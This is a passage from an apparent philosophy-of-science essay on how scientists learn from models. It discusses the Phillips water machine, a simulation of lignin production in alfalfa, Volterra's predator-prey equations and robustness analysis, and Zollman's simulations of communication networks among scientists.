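Margaret Morrison and Mary Morgan argue in their edited book *Models as Mediators* (1999) that people can learn from models, such as Phillips's home-made machine, because models are partly independent of both theory and data. A model that only restated a theory could not show how the theory applies to a particular case, and one that only summarised data could not explain the data.

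The water machine fits this description well. Phillips and Newlyn combined parts of several theories, the new categories of national accounting, what Newlyn knew about shipping contracts and what Phillips knew about pumps. Neither Keynes's book nor any set of economic statistics contained instructions for making a tank. The machine's behavior follows from the combination, and someone who knows only the theory or only the statistics may not foresee it.

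In a review for Times Higher Education, *A manual of model behaviour* (2000), the economist Paul Anand objected that the book more often states than argues that models can mediate because of this independence. He has a point, since a garden fountain is also independent of economic theory and data, yet nobody learns economics from it. Independence helps explain how a model can surprise its makers, but not why they should believe the surprising result. They have reason to believe it only if the water is subject to some of the same limits as money, and Phillips and Newlyn had to find out which ones.

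### The machine as a tool

Knuuttila (2011) argues in *Modelling and representing* that philosophers have focused too narrowly on how a single model relates to a single target. She proposes that we see models as epistemic tools. People make these objects from particular materials to study certain questions, and they learn by building and manipulating them. On this view, a simplification can be part of the method rather than a fault to correct later, because a limited object leaves fewer possibilities to think through.

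A failed successor to the machine supports Knuuttila's view. In the 1980s the Dutch central bank commissioned a computer animation, FYSIOEN, to explain its mathematical model of the economy as a system of flowing water. According to de Vries, viewers saw coloured areas grow and shrink but could not tell which way the water was moving. Some areas filled up although no tap had opened. The animation followed the bank's equations but broke the laws of hydraulics, which the real water in the Phillips machine could not do. As a result, what viewers knew about water no longer helped them understand the model.

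Sartori, in *Representation and Artefactualism*, places views like Knuuttila's in a broad camp opposed to explaining models by representation. Knuuttila's own position is milder, since she accepts that many models represent their targets. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Models and Representation*, regard her approach as complementary to theirs, which seems right. A student who uses the machine to work out what Keynes meant needs a good tool, but it doesn't have to represent an actual country. A central banker who wants to predict a country's income next year also needs the machine to represent that country accurately.

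### From litres to money in four steps

Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *The Turn of the Valve*, use the machine to explain how this second kind of use works. They imagine economists at the central bank of Guatemala in 1953. An American company has stopped buying the country's chicle, the raw material of chewing gum, and the economists want to know what the lost exports will do. They turn the exports valve to "closed". The flow of income falls, the level in the surplus tank rises, and the pen that records the interest rate drops. (The bank did buy a machine, but no public record shows how anyone used it, so the scene is partly invented.)

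The water can represent amounts of money only after somebody fixes a scale. In one of Frigg and Nguyen's examples, a litre of water stands for a trillion pounds, so three litres in the foreign-owned tank stand for three trillion pounds. They call such a scale, together with the list of what each part stands for, an "interpretation". Unlike the last of Hughes's three steps, in which somebody turns a result into a claim about the world, an interpretation comes first and doesn't require an actual country. It makes the pipes a model of *an* economy. If the tanks stood for schools and the water for students, the same pipes would be a model of an education system.

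Four further things make the machine a representation of Guatemala. The first is *denotation*, which means that the economists let the machine stand for the Guatemalan economy. They can do this just by saying that it does.

The second part is *exemplification*. An object exemplifies a property if it has the property and the people using the object treat the property as relevant and can find out about it. A paint shop's sample card exemplifies a shade of red because it is that shade and draws attention to it. The card is also rectangular, but in a paint shop it is not a sample of rectangles. Similarly, the machine is made of plastic and depends on a pump, but economists ignore both facts. In a plumber's showroom, it could exemplify a good pump. There is no money in the pipes, so Frigg and Nguyen allow the machine to have economic properties through the scale. It exemplifies a fall in income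 when the water that stands for income slows down and the economists are watching for that.

The next step is *keying-up*, which turns what the machine exemplifies into a possible claim about the target. On a map with a scale of 1:20,000,000, for example, the key converts the 29 centimetres between Paris and New York into 5,800 kilometres. For the machine, Frigg and Nguyen suggest a key that converts every exact figure into a range extending 4 per cent either side of it. If the pen shows an interest rate of 5 per cent, the economists should conclude only that the rate will be between 4.8 and 5.2 per cent.

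The last part is *imputation*. The economists ascribe the keyed-up result to Guatemala and so arrive at a hypothesis, which may be false.

This four-part account is more informative than Hughes's version, because it shows separately how water comes to represent money and how a result about money becomes a claim about a country. De Vries traces the 4 per cent figure to Phillips's 1950 paper, where it describes the accuracy of the machine's calculations. It measures how closely the water follows the equations that Phillips built in, not how closely Guatemala follows them. An economist who used this key would therefore be treating the theory as exactly right and only the machine as imprecise. A looser key, which Frigg and Nguyen also allow, would carry over only the direction of a change, such as a fall in income when exports fall. That is easier to defend, though it too needs evidence from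 outside the machine.

Users can also change what the parts mean. The machines often leaked, which their makers at first saw as a technical fault. Some economists later interpreted the leaked water as money passing into the black economy. But the amount that leaked depended on the condition of the seals, so nobody could use it to estimate undeclared income.

### A real economy or only a theory?

There is a good case that people learned only about a theory. Phillips built the machine to make existing equations easier to follow, and what happens when a valve opens depends on the curves that he and the operator chose. The size of the multiplier, for example, depends on how much of any extra income households spend. An extra billion of investment raises income by two billion if they spend half, and by five billion if they spend four-fifths. The machine will show either result, depending on the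 shape of a slot, and running it cannot establish which shape is right for Britain. De Vries adds that economists moved away from the kind of theory behind the machine in the 1970s, when many countries had both high inflation and a stagnant economy. Someone who had learned economics from the machine would have been poorly prepared for those years, because Phillips never managed to build inflation into it.

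Morgan gives a more generous answer. The flows on the machine correspond to categories in the national accounts, so a user can put in real figures and compare the results with others. Economists who ran it found that they could tell many plausible stories about the world of the 1950s, and some implausible ones. According to Liberty Street Economics (2012), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the Reserve Bank of New Zealand has a working machine that its owners have adjusted to model the New Zealand economy. However, adjusting a model to fit a country only adds known facts to it. To learn new facts from the model, somebody has to check its results against figures that were not used to adjust it, and a plausible story is no substitute for that check.

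Both answers seem right about different lessons. Some of what people learned depends only on bookkeeping. If more money goes into an account than comes out, the balance grows, both in Guatemala and in the machine's surplus tank. A student who learns from the machine to ask where saved money goes, or whether a figure is a stock or a flow, can ask the same questions about any real economy. (Even here the water can mislead, because banks create new money when they lend, while on the machine someone has to let in extra water from a spare tank.) The other lessons depend on how people behave, such as how much they spend or how firms respond to a higher interest rate. Economists can use the machine only to get ideas about what might happen in these cases, and they have to check those ideas against what people actually do.

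## A simulation of lignin production in plants: a discovery made while building a model

Phillips and Newlyn had a theory of the whole economy to follow when they laid out their pipes, but people who model the chemistry of living cells usually have no comparable theory. For *Building Simulations from the Ground Up*, MacLeod and Nersessian (2013) spent four years observing and interviewing researchers in two laboratories that build such models. They found that modellers piece a model together from published measurements, borrowed mathematics and trial runs.

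One of these modellers, a graduate student, set out to simulate how alfalfa plants make lignin. He ended up proposing that something was missing from a chemical pathway biologists had accepted for twenty years. Sanjay Chandrasekharan and Nancy Nersessian analysed the case in "Building Cognition" (*Cognitive Science*, 2015), and Nersessian tells it at length in *Interdisciplinarity in the Making* (2022). She calls the student G10 to keep him anonymous. He had a degree in electrical engineering and a master's in bioengineering, and had taken a couple of biology courses without laboratory work.

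### The plants and the data

Lignin stiffens plant cell walls, which lets plants stand upright. It also sticks to the surrounding cellulose, which makes turning plants into fuel expensive. Biofuel researchers had bred genetically modified alfalfa with less lignin, but nobody could explain the composition of some of the plants, so the researchers asked the laboratory for help.

Lignin has three main building blocks, H, G and S. The plant makes all three from the amino acid phenylalanine through a branching chain of reactions, each of which depends on an enzyme. The researchers had produced seven kinds of plant, each short of one enzyme, and measured the amount of lignin and the proportions of H, G and S in stem segments of different ages. In ordinary alfalfa, the ratio of S to G rises from 0.09 in the youngest segments to 0.64 in the oldest. G10 left out one of the seven kinds because nobody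 had managed to measure the activity of the enzyme it was short of.

The data arrived slowly because the biologists would not share unpublished results and sometimes took a month or two to answer a question. While he waited, G10 built a practice model of lignin production in poplar, a tree on which plenty of data had been published.

### From pathway to equations

Like Phillips's equation for stocks, each equation in the poplar model gives the rate at which one compound builds up, as production minus use. The speed *v* of a reaction depends on the amount *X* of a compound as follows:

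*v* = *k* *X*^*g*

Here *k* sets the overall pace and *g* measures how strongly the reaction responds to the compound. If *g* is 1, doubling *X* doubles the speed, and if *g* is ½, doubling *X* raises it by about 41 per cent. Twenty-seven of these constants were unknown. G10 set the ones that made little difference to values that seemed biologically reasonable. A computer then searched for values of the rest that minimized the sum of squared errors against the measurements. No single set fit best, so a good fit did not show that he had found the right constants, and he kept a small group of models.

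The modellers and biologists studying alfalfa published their results together in *Integrative Analysis of Transgenic Alfalfa (Medicago sativa L.) Suggests New Metabolic Control* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2011). They avoid most of the unknown constants by assuming a steady state, in which the plant uses up each compound as fast as it makes it. They set the flow into the pathway, *v*₁, to 1, so every other flow is a fraction of it. The measured proportions of the building blocks add further conditions. For example, H makes up 7 per cent of the building blocks in the youngest segments, so 7 per cent of the total flow into lignin must go to H.

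Many sets of flows still satisfy all these conditions. For ordinary plants, the team chose the set that yields the most lignin, assuming that stem tissue has evolved to do this. They warn that this assumption can fail when the plant needs other products, such as pigments. For each modified plant, they limited the flow through the weakened enzyme and assumed that the plant otherwise changes as little as possible. They looked for the flows *v*ᵢ that minimize Σ(*v*ᵢ − *w*ᵢ)², where *w*ᵢ are the flows in the ordinary plant.

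### Where the model failed

For four of the six kinds of modified plant, no set of flows fitted both the accepted pathway and the measurements.

The first two reactions show why. The enzyme PAL turns phenylalanine into cinnamic acid, and the enzyme C4H turns cinnamic acid into the next compound. In one kind of plant, C4H worked at only 45 per cent of its normal level. No other reaction in the accepted pathway uses cinnamic acid, so the second flow, *v*₂, must equal *v*₁, which is 1. But the weakened enzyme allows a flow of at most 0.45.

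G10 added a new flow, *v*₂₂, through which the surplus could leave the pathway at cinnamic acid. With this flow, *v*₁ = *v*₂ + *v*₂₂, and *v*₂₂ must be at least 0.55. The team then added two more exits further along the pathway, after which every case had a solution.

The failure had already shown, by arithmetic from the measurements, that the accepted pathway could not be right if the flows were steady and the supply of phenylalanine stayed the same. It did not show that the exits are real, because a plant short of C4H might turn less phenylalanine into cinnamic acid, leaving no surplus. The better evidence for the exits was chemistry that biologists already knew. Plants can make salicylic acid from cinnamic acid. The second exit leads to the flavonoids, a family of compounds that includes flower pigments, and chemists had found the compound at the third exit built into the lignin of modified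 alfalfa.

### An unknown compound

The exits did not explain the odd proportions of G and S. Plants short of an enzyme called CCoAOMT lost a lot of G and hardly any S, although the enzyme acts before the routes to G and S separate, so a shortage should reduce both. G10 had also inferred from the layout of the pathway, without any computing, that some of the reactions must be able to run backwards. According to the review *Mathematical models of lignin biosynthesis*, reversible reactions did not explain the proportions either.

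The team proposed that some of the enzymes are grouped into two channels, one for G and one for S, in which one enzyme passes its product directly to the next. To test whether the ordinary speeds of the reactions could explain the shift without channels, they built a small model of that part of the pathway and ran it 10,000 times with random values for its 16 constants. When they cut CCoAOMT by 80 per cent, only about 5 per cent of the usable runs showed a marked rise in S relative to G. Plants short of a neighbouring enzyme, CCR1, also have relatively more S, but none of the runs reproduced this. With more flexible equations, about 3 per cent of runs did.

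Lee and colleagues concluded that reaction speeds alone were an unlikely explanation, but they did not claim to have ruled it out. They were right to be cautious, because natural selection does not set constants at random. Plants could still have a combination that is rare among random draws.

The strangest result was that plants short of the first enzyme, PAL, had more S relative to G, while plants short of the second, C4H, had less. Both enzymes act before the pathway branches, so a shortage of either should have had the same effect further down. Cinnamic acid lies between the two enzymes, so a plant short of PAL makes less of it, and in a plant short of C4H it piles up. G10's model now had an exit at that point. He proposed that some of the cinnamic acid leaving there turns into an unknown compound, X, which favours the G channel over the S channel. A plant short of PAL would then have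 little X and relatively more S, and a plant short of C4H would have the reverse.

G10 told Nersessian's group that he could not have found this without modelling. That seems a little too strong, because anyone with the data could have reasoned from cinnamic acid to X on paper. But nobody had, and he put an exit there because the first model failed.

### Could any model be repaired this way?

An obvious objection is that a modeller can make a flexible model match almost anything by adding an unknown element with convenient effects.

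G10 had less freedom than that. He used one compound, X, for both kinds of plant, whereas an arbitrary repair might have corrected each kind separately. He also had good reason to derive X from cinnamic acid, which rises in one kind of plant and falls in the other. Derived this way, X could not have explained two shortages that shifted the ratio in the same direction. But it could have explained opposite shifts regardless of which kind of plant shifted in which direction, because he was free to decide which channel X favoured. So the two results that led him to X are only weak evidence for it.

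Another comparison in the same data gives better support. If X favours the G channel, plants with little X should resemble plants in which the G channel itself is partly blocked. Plants short of PAL had much the same proportions of G and S as plants short of CCoAOMT, at least in the older parts of the stem. The biologists could also search for X by looking for a product of cinnamic acid that is scarce in one kind of plant and plentiful in another.

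The opposite effects of PAL and C4H had at least one other possible explanation. Experiments on tobacco had suggested that the two enzymes may sit close together in the cell. Lee and colleagues note that nobody had direct evidence of this in alfalfa, but that does not rule it out.

The channels are more vulnerable to the objection. The team suggested testing them by reducing an enzyme called CCR2, which should lower S more than G. But other researchers had already removed CCR2 from a close relative of alfalfa, and the ratio of S to G had risen. Lee and colleagues replied that the two species may work differently, since the normal ratio in alfalfa is about twice as high. That may be so, but a hypothesis can't be refuted if its defenders can attribute every contrary result to the species. They did at least say that only further experiments on alfalfa could settle the matter. A year later, Lee,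 Escamilla-Treviño and colleagues still described such mismatches as only "partly reconciled" in *Functional Analysis of Metabolic Channeling and Regulation in Lignin Biosynthesis* (2012).

### What the experiment found

Salicylic acid, which plants use as a signal when disease attacks, was a natural candidate for X. The biologists measured it in the stems of many modified alfalfa plants, using bacteria that glow in its presence. Plants that had lost more lignin contained more salicylic acid.

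Nersessian writes that these experiments confirmed G10's hypothesis and identified X. The measurements are not enough to show this, and Lee and colleagues call salicylic acid only a "potential mediator". G10 had proposed X to explain the ratio of S to G, but the biologists compared salicylic acid with the total amount of lignin. They also did not measure salicylic acid in plants short of PAL, where X should be scarce.

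Salicylic acid also rose in plants whose weakened enzyme acts well after cinnamic acid, which puzzled the team. They suggested that when less material flows through the pathway, the plant has more shikimate, another compound, left over and can make salicylic acid from that instead. In that case low lignin production raises salicylic acid, whereas X was a cause of changes in lignin. Both could be true, and the correlation is consistent with either.

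The model alone only suggested that some product of cinnamic acid controls the balance between G and S. It took an experiment to show that salicylic acid rises as lignin falls. This made salicylic acid a serious candidate for X, but did not show that it was X. That would require raising or lowering salicylic acid without altering the enzymes of the pathway, and seeing whether the ratio of S to G shifts as G10 predicted.

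### Builder and model as one reasoning system

Nersessian asks how someone who knew so little biology could come up with X. She answers that scientists often reason by creating a model, adapting it and evaluating the result, instead of working from premises to a conclusion. She calls this model-based reasoning.

Some of it happens in the modeller's head. The modellers she studied thought in terms like "an increase in this produces a decrease in that", and followed only a few compounds at a time, usually with a sketch in front of them. One described going through an equation step by step to get a feel for it, while tracing the steps in her notebook with a finger. A computer can follow the whole pathway at once, with exact numbers, and run it thousands of times, but the idea of a missing compound came from G10.

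In Nersessian's account, the modeller guesses what might fix a mismatch and the computer works out what would follow. The result improves the modeller's mental picture, which leads to a better guess. After many rounds, she argues, the modeller and computer work as a single "coupled" system. She contrasts this with Paul Humphreys's view that computer simulation is an instrument that extends human abilities, as a telescope extends sight. Unlike an astronomer's telescope, which is finished before it is used, G10's model developed together with his understanding of it. This also blurs Morgan's distinction between constructing a model and manipulating it, since G10 had to keep running the unfinished model to find out how to build it.

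The case supports a modest version of this claim, that G10 got further with the model than he would have on his own. It is harder to say whether he and the model formed one reasoning system, but the answer doesn't affect what we should believe about alfalfa. Nersessian herself says that the human still has to draw the inferences and decide what to try next.

Modellers told Nersessian that they needed to develop "a feeling for the model", and G10 came to trust his enough to question an established pathway. She thinks he had some grounds. The data, the pathway and the constants all limited one another, and he had tried many other changes that did not fit. He also pointed out that five fitted versions of the model made similar predictions, but all five used the same pathway and would share any mistake in it. Nersessian accepts that even a well-fitted model is underdetermined, meaning that other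 models could fit the same data. One experimenter called a model that merely reproduces existing data a "tautology".

A feeling for the model is probably most useful for deciding which experiments are worth doing. G10's collaborators had been slow to answer his questions, but the prediction of X got their attention, and they measured salicylic acid.

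## Volterra's fish and Zollman's scientists: does the result depend on the false assumptions?

The five versions of the lignin model all relied on the same pathway, so comparing them could not test that pathway. One way to check whether a result comes from a false assumption is to change the assumption and see whether the result still holds, which philosophers call robustness analysis. A well-known result in ecology has held up under many such changes, while a newer one, from a simulation of how scientists share their findings, has held up under only some.

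### Sharks in the fish markets

In the 1920s the Italian zoologist Umberto D'Ancona studied the records of fish markets on the Adriatic. During the First World War, when there was much less fishing, predators such as sharks and rays had made up an unusually large part of the catch. These are his figures for the port of Fiume, now Rijeka in Croatia:

| Year | Predators' share of the catch |
|---|---|
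| 1914 | 11.9% |
| 1915 | 21.4% |
| 1916 | 22.1% |
| 1917 | 21.2% |
| 1918 | 36.4% |
| 1919 | 27.3% |
| 1920 | 16.0% |
| 1921 | 15.9% |
| 1922 | 14.8% |
| 1923 | 10.7% |

A pause in fishing ought to help all fish, so it is not obvious why it should help predators more. D'Ancona asked the mathematician Vito Volterra why, and Volterra published an answer in 1926.

Almost every introduction to ecological modelling begins with the equations that Volterra used, as Justus (2014) remarks in *Methodological Individualism in Ecology*. Let *V* be the number of prey and *P* the number of predators:

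*dV/dt* = *rV* − *aVP*

*dP/dt* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *r* is the prey's growth rate without predators, *a* is the rate at which each predator captures prey, *b* is the number of new predators each capture supports, and *m* is the predators' death rate. Neither population changes when *P* = *r*/*a* and *V* = *m*/(*ab*). At that point, the number of predators depends on how fast the prey breed, and the number of prey depends on how fast the predators die.

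Suppose that *r* is 1, *a* is 0.1, and *b* and *m* are both 0.5. The populations balance at 10 prey and 10 predators. If fishing boats then remove a fraction *f* = 0.2 of each population per unit of time, the prey's growth rate falls to 0.8, the predators' death rate rises to 0.7, and the new balance is 14 prey and 8 predators. Fishing has increased the number of prey and reduced the predators' share of the total from 50 to 36 per cent. When a war stops the fishing, the change reverses.

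The populations in this model usually cycle around their balance values. Prey become plentiful, predators feed well and multiply, the prey crash, and the predators starve. Volterra showed that the average populations over a complete cycle equal the balance values. The prey population grows at a rate of *r* − *aP* per fish. Over a full cycle the prey return to their starting number, so this rate must average zero, and *P* must average *r*/*a*. The same argument works for *V*.

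The model fits the market figures less closely than it seems to. In the model, if the populations are in balance when fishing stops, both at first grow at the same rate, and the predators' share rises only after the extra prey have fed more predators. At Fiume the share nearly doubled within a year, which may be too fast for the model, though it is hard to tell without knowing how fast the real fish bred. The figures also cover only fish that were sold. If boats stayed closer to shore during the war, or hungry townspeople bought sharks that fishermen used to throw back, the predators' share of sales could have risen without any change in the fish populations.

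### Which assumptions matter

Volterra's equations misdescribe the Adriatic in many ways. They reduce hundreds of species to two populations, predators and prey. The prey would multiply without limit if nothing ate them. The predators eat nothing else, never get full and never get in one another's way. All fish in a population are alike whatever their age, they mix evenly through the water, and their number need not be whole.

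We can replace some of these assumptions and work out the new balance, keeping the other numbers the same. In the table, "limited food" means the sea can feed at most 50 prey. "Slow eaters" are predators that spend 0.2 units of time on each capture. "Crowded" predators harm one another, which adds 0.2*P*² deaths. The predators in the last row hunt the prey but live on other food. They would multiply at a rate of 2 if they had the sea to themselves, and crowding adds 0.4*P*² deaths.

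| Version of the model | Balance without fishing | Balance with fishing | Predators' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volterra's own | 10 prey, 10 predators | 14 prey, 8 predators | falls from 50% to 36% |
| Limited food for prey | 10 prey, 8 predators | 14 prey, 5.2 predators | falls from 44% to 27% |
| Limited food, slow eaters | 12.5 prey, 9.4 predators | 19.4 prey, 5.7 predators | falls from 43% to 23% |
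| Crowded predators | 50 prey, 10 predators | 46 prey, 8 predators | falls from 17% to 15% |
| Limited food, predators that live on other food | 25 prey, 5 predators | 17.5 prey, 4.5 predators | rises from 17% to 20% |

When predators are crowded, fishing reduces the number of prey, so the surprising claim that fishing leaves more prey in the sea is not always true. The predators' share still falls, and D'Ancona's figures measured only that share.

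Simple bookkeeping explains why the share is so hard to shift. At the balance, predators must eat exactly the surplus that the prey produce, (*r* − *f*)*V*. Those meals support *b*(*r* − *f*)*V* new predators, which must exactly replace the (*m* + *f*)*P* that die or end up in nets. Therefore:

*P*/*V* = *b*(*r* − *f*) / (*m* + *f*)

More fishing makes the top of this fraction smaller and the bottom larger. The capture rate *a* has dropped out, and the calculation doesn't depend on how predators hunt. It does depend on predators needing to eat the prey in order to breed, which is why the result reverses in the last row of the table. A biologist who doubts Volterra's explanation should therefore worry more about what the sharks of the Adriatic ate than about the model allowing fractional numbers of sharks.

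### From equations to individual animals

Every version in the table treats a population as a smooth quantity. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) dropped this assumption too. They wrote two simulations that follow each animal separately, so animals come in whole numbers and meet by chance. One of these adds a poison to a well-known teaching simulation in which wolves and sheep wander at random, and wolves that fail to find sheep run out of energy and die.

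The Volterra principle, as Weisberg and Reisman call it, applies beyond fish. It implies that anything that kills both predators and prey (a "general biocide"), such as a broad insecticide, favours the prey. They found that the principle holds under different numerical settings (parameter robustness), under different assumptions about what affects what (structural robustness), and in simulations of individuals as well as in equations (representational robustness).

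Citrus growers in California had long relied on a ladybird to control a pest called the cottony cushion scale. When they sprayed DDT in the 1940s, the pest returned in large numbers. This fits the principle but is weak support for it, because DDT killed the ladybirds far more readily than it killed the scale, and the principle is about poisons that kill both.

Räz argues in *The Volterra Principle Generalized* that the versions of the model should not be counted as independent evidence, because they amount to one general model. The table supports him. Most of its rows agree because they share the same few dependencies. Knowing this is more useful than adding a tenth or twentieth version, which would hardly make the result more credible.

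### Can false models add up to a truth?

The ecologist Richard Levins made the best-known case for this way of working in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), where he wrote that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies." He thought that no manageable model of a population could be general, realistic and precise at once. He therefore argued that ecologists should study the same problem with several models that share a central biological assumption but simplify the rest in different ways. If the models give the same result, it probably comes from the shared assumption rather than the simplifications.

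Wimsatt took up the idea and added other uses for false models, listing a dozen in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories*. A model that is wrong in a known place can serve as a baseline, because the gap between its predictions and the data shows where something is missing. The lignin modeller used the accepted pathway this way when he found that it had no outlet for surplus cinnamic acid.

Mäki (2009) objects in *Models and truth* that Wimsatt treats all the falsehoods in models as errors, although modellers adopt many of them on purpose. He also complains that several of Wimsatt's dozen uses for false models involve moving from a simple model to a more detailed one, as if detail made a model truer. On Mäki's view, Volterra's two equations could already be true about the one mechanism they isolate. The table gives some support to both of them. Adding a limit on food changed nothing important,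 which favours Mäki, but nobody could have known that without building the more detailed model.

Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober attacked Levins's argument in 1993. They argued that if we know one of several models is true, but not which, then any result they all share must be true. But Levins was writing about models that are all false, and their agreement proves nothing about the world, because they may share a mistake. Orzack and Sober also asked what it could mean for models to be "independent". Two witnesses are independent if neither has talked to the other, but modellers usually make a new model by altering an old one.

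Biologists had already had such an experience, which Wimsatt himself discussed. By the 1970s there were about a dozen mathematical models of group selection, in which natural selection favours some whole groups of animals over others. Nearly all of them implied that group selection could hardly ever matter. In 1978 the biologist Michael Wade pointed out that the models shared several simplifications that counted against it. For example, they put migrants from all the groups into a single pool before founding new groups, which wipes out most of the differences between groups that selection could act on. The models agreed because they shared such assumptions, so their agreement was not evidence that group selection rarely matters among real animals.

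Levins replied in 1993 that Orzack and Sober had left out the evidence for the shared assumption. Biologists, he said, have often observed that it holds, at least roughly, and they vary the other assumptions to find out whether the conclusion really follows from it. Weisberg similarly argues that robustness analysis leads to a conditional claim: other things being equal, if predators and prey depend on each other in a certain way, then a general biocide favours the prey. Only observation can settle whether they depend on each other in that way in a particular sea.

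This reply seems right, but accepting it means conceding most of Orzack and Sober's point. Agreement among models is evidence about which conclusions follow from which assumptions, and it becomes evidence about fish only when someone adds observations of fish. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova also objected in 2011 that modellers seldom vary all their false assumptions. The table above is an example, since every row assumes that the populations reach a balance and that fish of all ages are alike.

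### Scientists who know less

Kevin Zollman (2007), in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, described conditions in which a group of scientists learns less when its members tell each other more, contrary to what most people would expect.

Zollman begins with four medical researchers and a new treatment. Everybody understands the old treatment well, so only tests of the new one teach anyone anything, and each researcher works on whichever treatment seems more likely to be better. They put the chance that the new one is better at 33, 49, 51 and 66 per cent, so only the last two test it. Suppose that it really is better, but both testers get slightly disappointing results. Each such result has a 40 per cent chance of occurring if the treatment is better and a 60 per cent chance if it is worse, so the chance that both testers get one is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent. If all four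 researchers hear both results, the most hopeful drops from 66 to 46 per cent and the others end up lower still. They all stop testing the new treatment and never discover their mistake. If the most hopeful researcher had heard only her own result, she would have dropped to about 56 per cent and carried on testing.

To see whether this happens more generally, Zollman adapted a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. It is an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals who follow rules. The old treatment works half the time and the new one works 50.1 per cent of the time, but the agents know only that the new one's rate is either 50.1 or 49.9 per cent. They start with random opinions. In each round, every agent tries her preferred treatment 1,000 times. She then uses her own results and those of the agents she is in touch with to revise her opinion by Bayes's rule,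 the standard formula for updating probabilities. A run ends when every agent has given up on the new treatment or every agent is more than 99.99 per cent sure that it is better.

Zollman compared a ring, in which each agent hears only from two neighbours, with a complete network, in which everyone hears from everyone. He also tried a wheel, which is a ring with one agent connected to all the others. He ran each network 10,000 times at several sizes. The ring settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, but the complete network was much faster.

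He then tested every possible network of up to six agents and found the same pattern. Four of the five most reliable six-agent networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. In a sparse network, only a few agents see a run of unlucky results, so somebody usually keeps testing the new treatment long enough to get better ones. When only one agent was still testing it, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody testing it in the next round.

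### Where the effect disappears

In a footnote, Zollman wrote that the order of the three networks stays the same however much better the new treatment is. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor checked this by comparing the ring with the complete network (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017). They used groups of 4 to 100 agents, batches of 1 to 6,000 trials, and success rates for the new treatment from 50.1 to 70 per cent, and ran each setting at least 10,000 times.

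For ten agents and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was below 2 percentage points once the new treatment worked 51 per cent of the time, and there was none at 52.5 per cent and above. The ring helps by limiting the spread of misleading results, which become rarer as the treatment improves. A short calculation shows that if the treatment works 50.1 per cent of the time, about 46 per cent of batches will be misleading, with fewer than 500 successes in 1,000 trials. That share falls to about a quarter at 51 per cent and about one in twenty at 52.5 per cent.

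Larger groups also have less to gain from the ring, because they gather so much data. With 100 agents and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network got the right answer in 99.12 per cent of runs and the ring in all of them. But the ring took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the complete network. Smaller batches increased the ring's advantage.

Rosenstock and colleagues never saw the complete network do better than the ring in this model. Zollman's footnote may therefore be strictly correct, if the ring keeps an advantage too small to measure. But it would still mislead anyone deciding how scientists should communicate, because the ring's advantage matters only when the problem is hard, with few researchers, little data at a time, and two options that are nearly equally good.

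In their overview of robustness analysis, Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen stress that finding that a result is *not* robust can be valuable. Here the failure showed researchers where to look for the effect. It also raised a doubt about the advice, because, as Rosenstock and colleagues observe, it would be odd to restrict the flow of data in just those cases where data are scarce. They suggest that scientists could instead be more stubborn, or agree on how much data they need before they drop a theory.

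Other simulations support this suggestion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agent-Based Modeling in the Philosophy of Science* (2023), when Kummerfeld and Zollman let agents occasionally test the option they thought was worse, a fully connected group did better than a sparsely connected one. Frey and Šešelja got a similar result by making agents slower to abandon the theory they were working on. In all these models, groups seem to do better when somebody keeps testing each option until there is enough evidence to choose. Zollman called this "transient diversity", and restricting communication is only one way to get it.

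As with the fish, the claim that survived differs from the one that first attracted attention. Transient diversity also has a drawback, since a group that keeps considering every option will be slow to adopt a good one. Wu and O'Connor (2022) consider this kind of harm when they compare ways of promoting transient diversity in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*

### Changing what the agents share

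Zollman's agents pass on their raw results, but scientists also tell each other what they think. Assaad (2025) compares three kinds of communication in *Why Models of Scientific Communication Disagree*. Ten agents try to find out whether a hypothesis is true, and each gets one new piece of evidence per round for 100 rounds. The same evidence goes into four parallel runs. The agents share their evidence in the first, move towards the average of their neighbours' opinions in the second, say only whether they believe the hypothesis in the third, and don't communicate in the fourth.

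Sharing evidence worked best when all the agents read it correctly. When the evidence was weak and some agents gave it too much or too little weight, sharing it was worse than not communicating at all, because the agents who misread evidence received more of it. Averaging worked best in that case, since the errors partly cancelled out. Saying only "yes" or "no" generally did worst. If a few unlucky agents said "no" early on, their neighbours would count this as evidence and say "no" too, and the group could settle on a false belief that its own evidence contradicted.

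Assaad's results don't show that Zollman was wrong about sharing evidence, because Assaad's model leaves out the step that causes the harm in Zollman's. Zollman's agents stop learning about the new treatment once they give up on it, while Assaad's receive new evidence in every round, whatever they believe. Assaad also averages the results over sparse and dense networks, so they don't test Zollman's comparison between the two. They do show that "communication" can mean quite different things in these simulations, and that advice based on one meaning may not hold for another.

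### Stomach ulcers

In a 2010 paper, Zollman applied a version of his model to a real case. In the early twentieth century, some doctors thought that bacteria caused stomach ulcers and others blamed acid. In the 1950s, the gastroenterologist Palmer published a large study that found no bacteria in the human stomach, and researchers dropped the bacterial theory. About thirty years later, Robin Warren and Barry Marshall discovered the bacterium that is a major cause of ulcers. Zollman suggested that things might have gone better if fewer people had heard of Palmer's result, or if more had been too stubborn to accept it.

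Frey and Šešelja doubt this in *What is the Epistemic Function of Highly Idealized Agent-Based Models*. They argue that an account of how something could come about, called a how-possibly explanation, can be worthless, so it isn't enough to defend the simulation by saying that it gives one. They borrow a joke from the economist Paul Pfleiderer about a model of drinking that leaves out liver disease, car accidents, lost jobs and every other "distortion", so that people in the model do best by drinking alcohol all day. The model describes a possible world, but that world differs from ours in so many ways at once that we can't learn from it what any one of the missing factors does.

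Frey and Šešelja therefore want modellers to vary the numbers within a range that fits the historical case and to replace the false assumptions with more realistic ones. When they did some of this in other work, sharing less had no benefit even in some typical cases of difficult research.

Their joke is unfair to one use of the simulation, which is as a counterexample. It shows that rational people who share all their evidence can do worse than people who share less. Before Zollman and the economists he drew on, it was natural to think this was impossible. A single clear counterexample is enough to refute that view, however unrealistic it is, and nobody needs to check whether it is robust. Šešelja makes a similar point in *Exploring Scientific Inquiry via Agent-Based Modeling*, where she treats the model as a proof of possibility about scientific rationality in the abstract.

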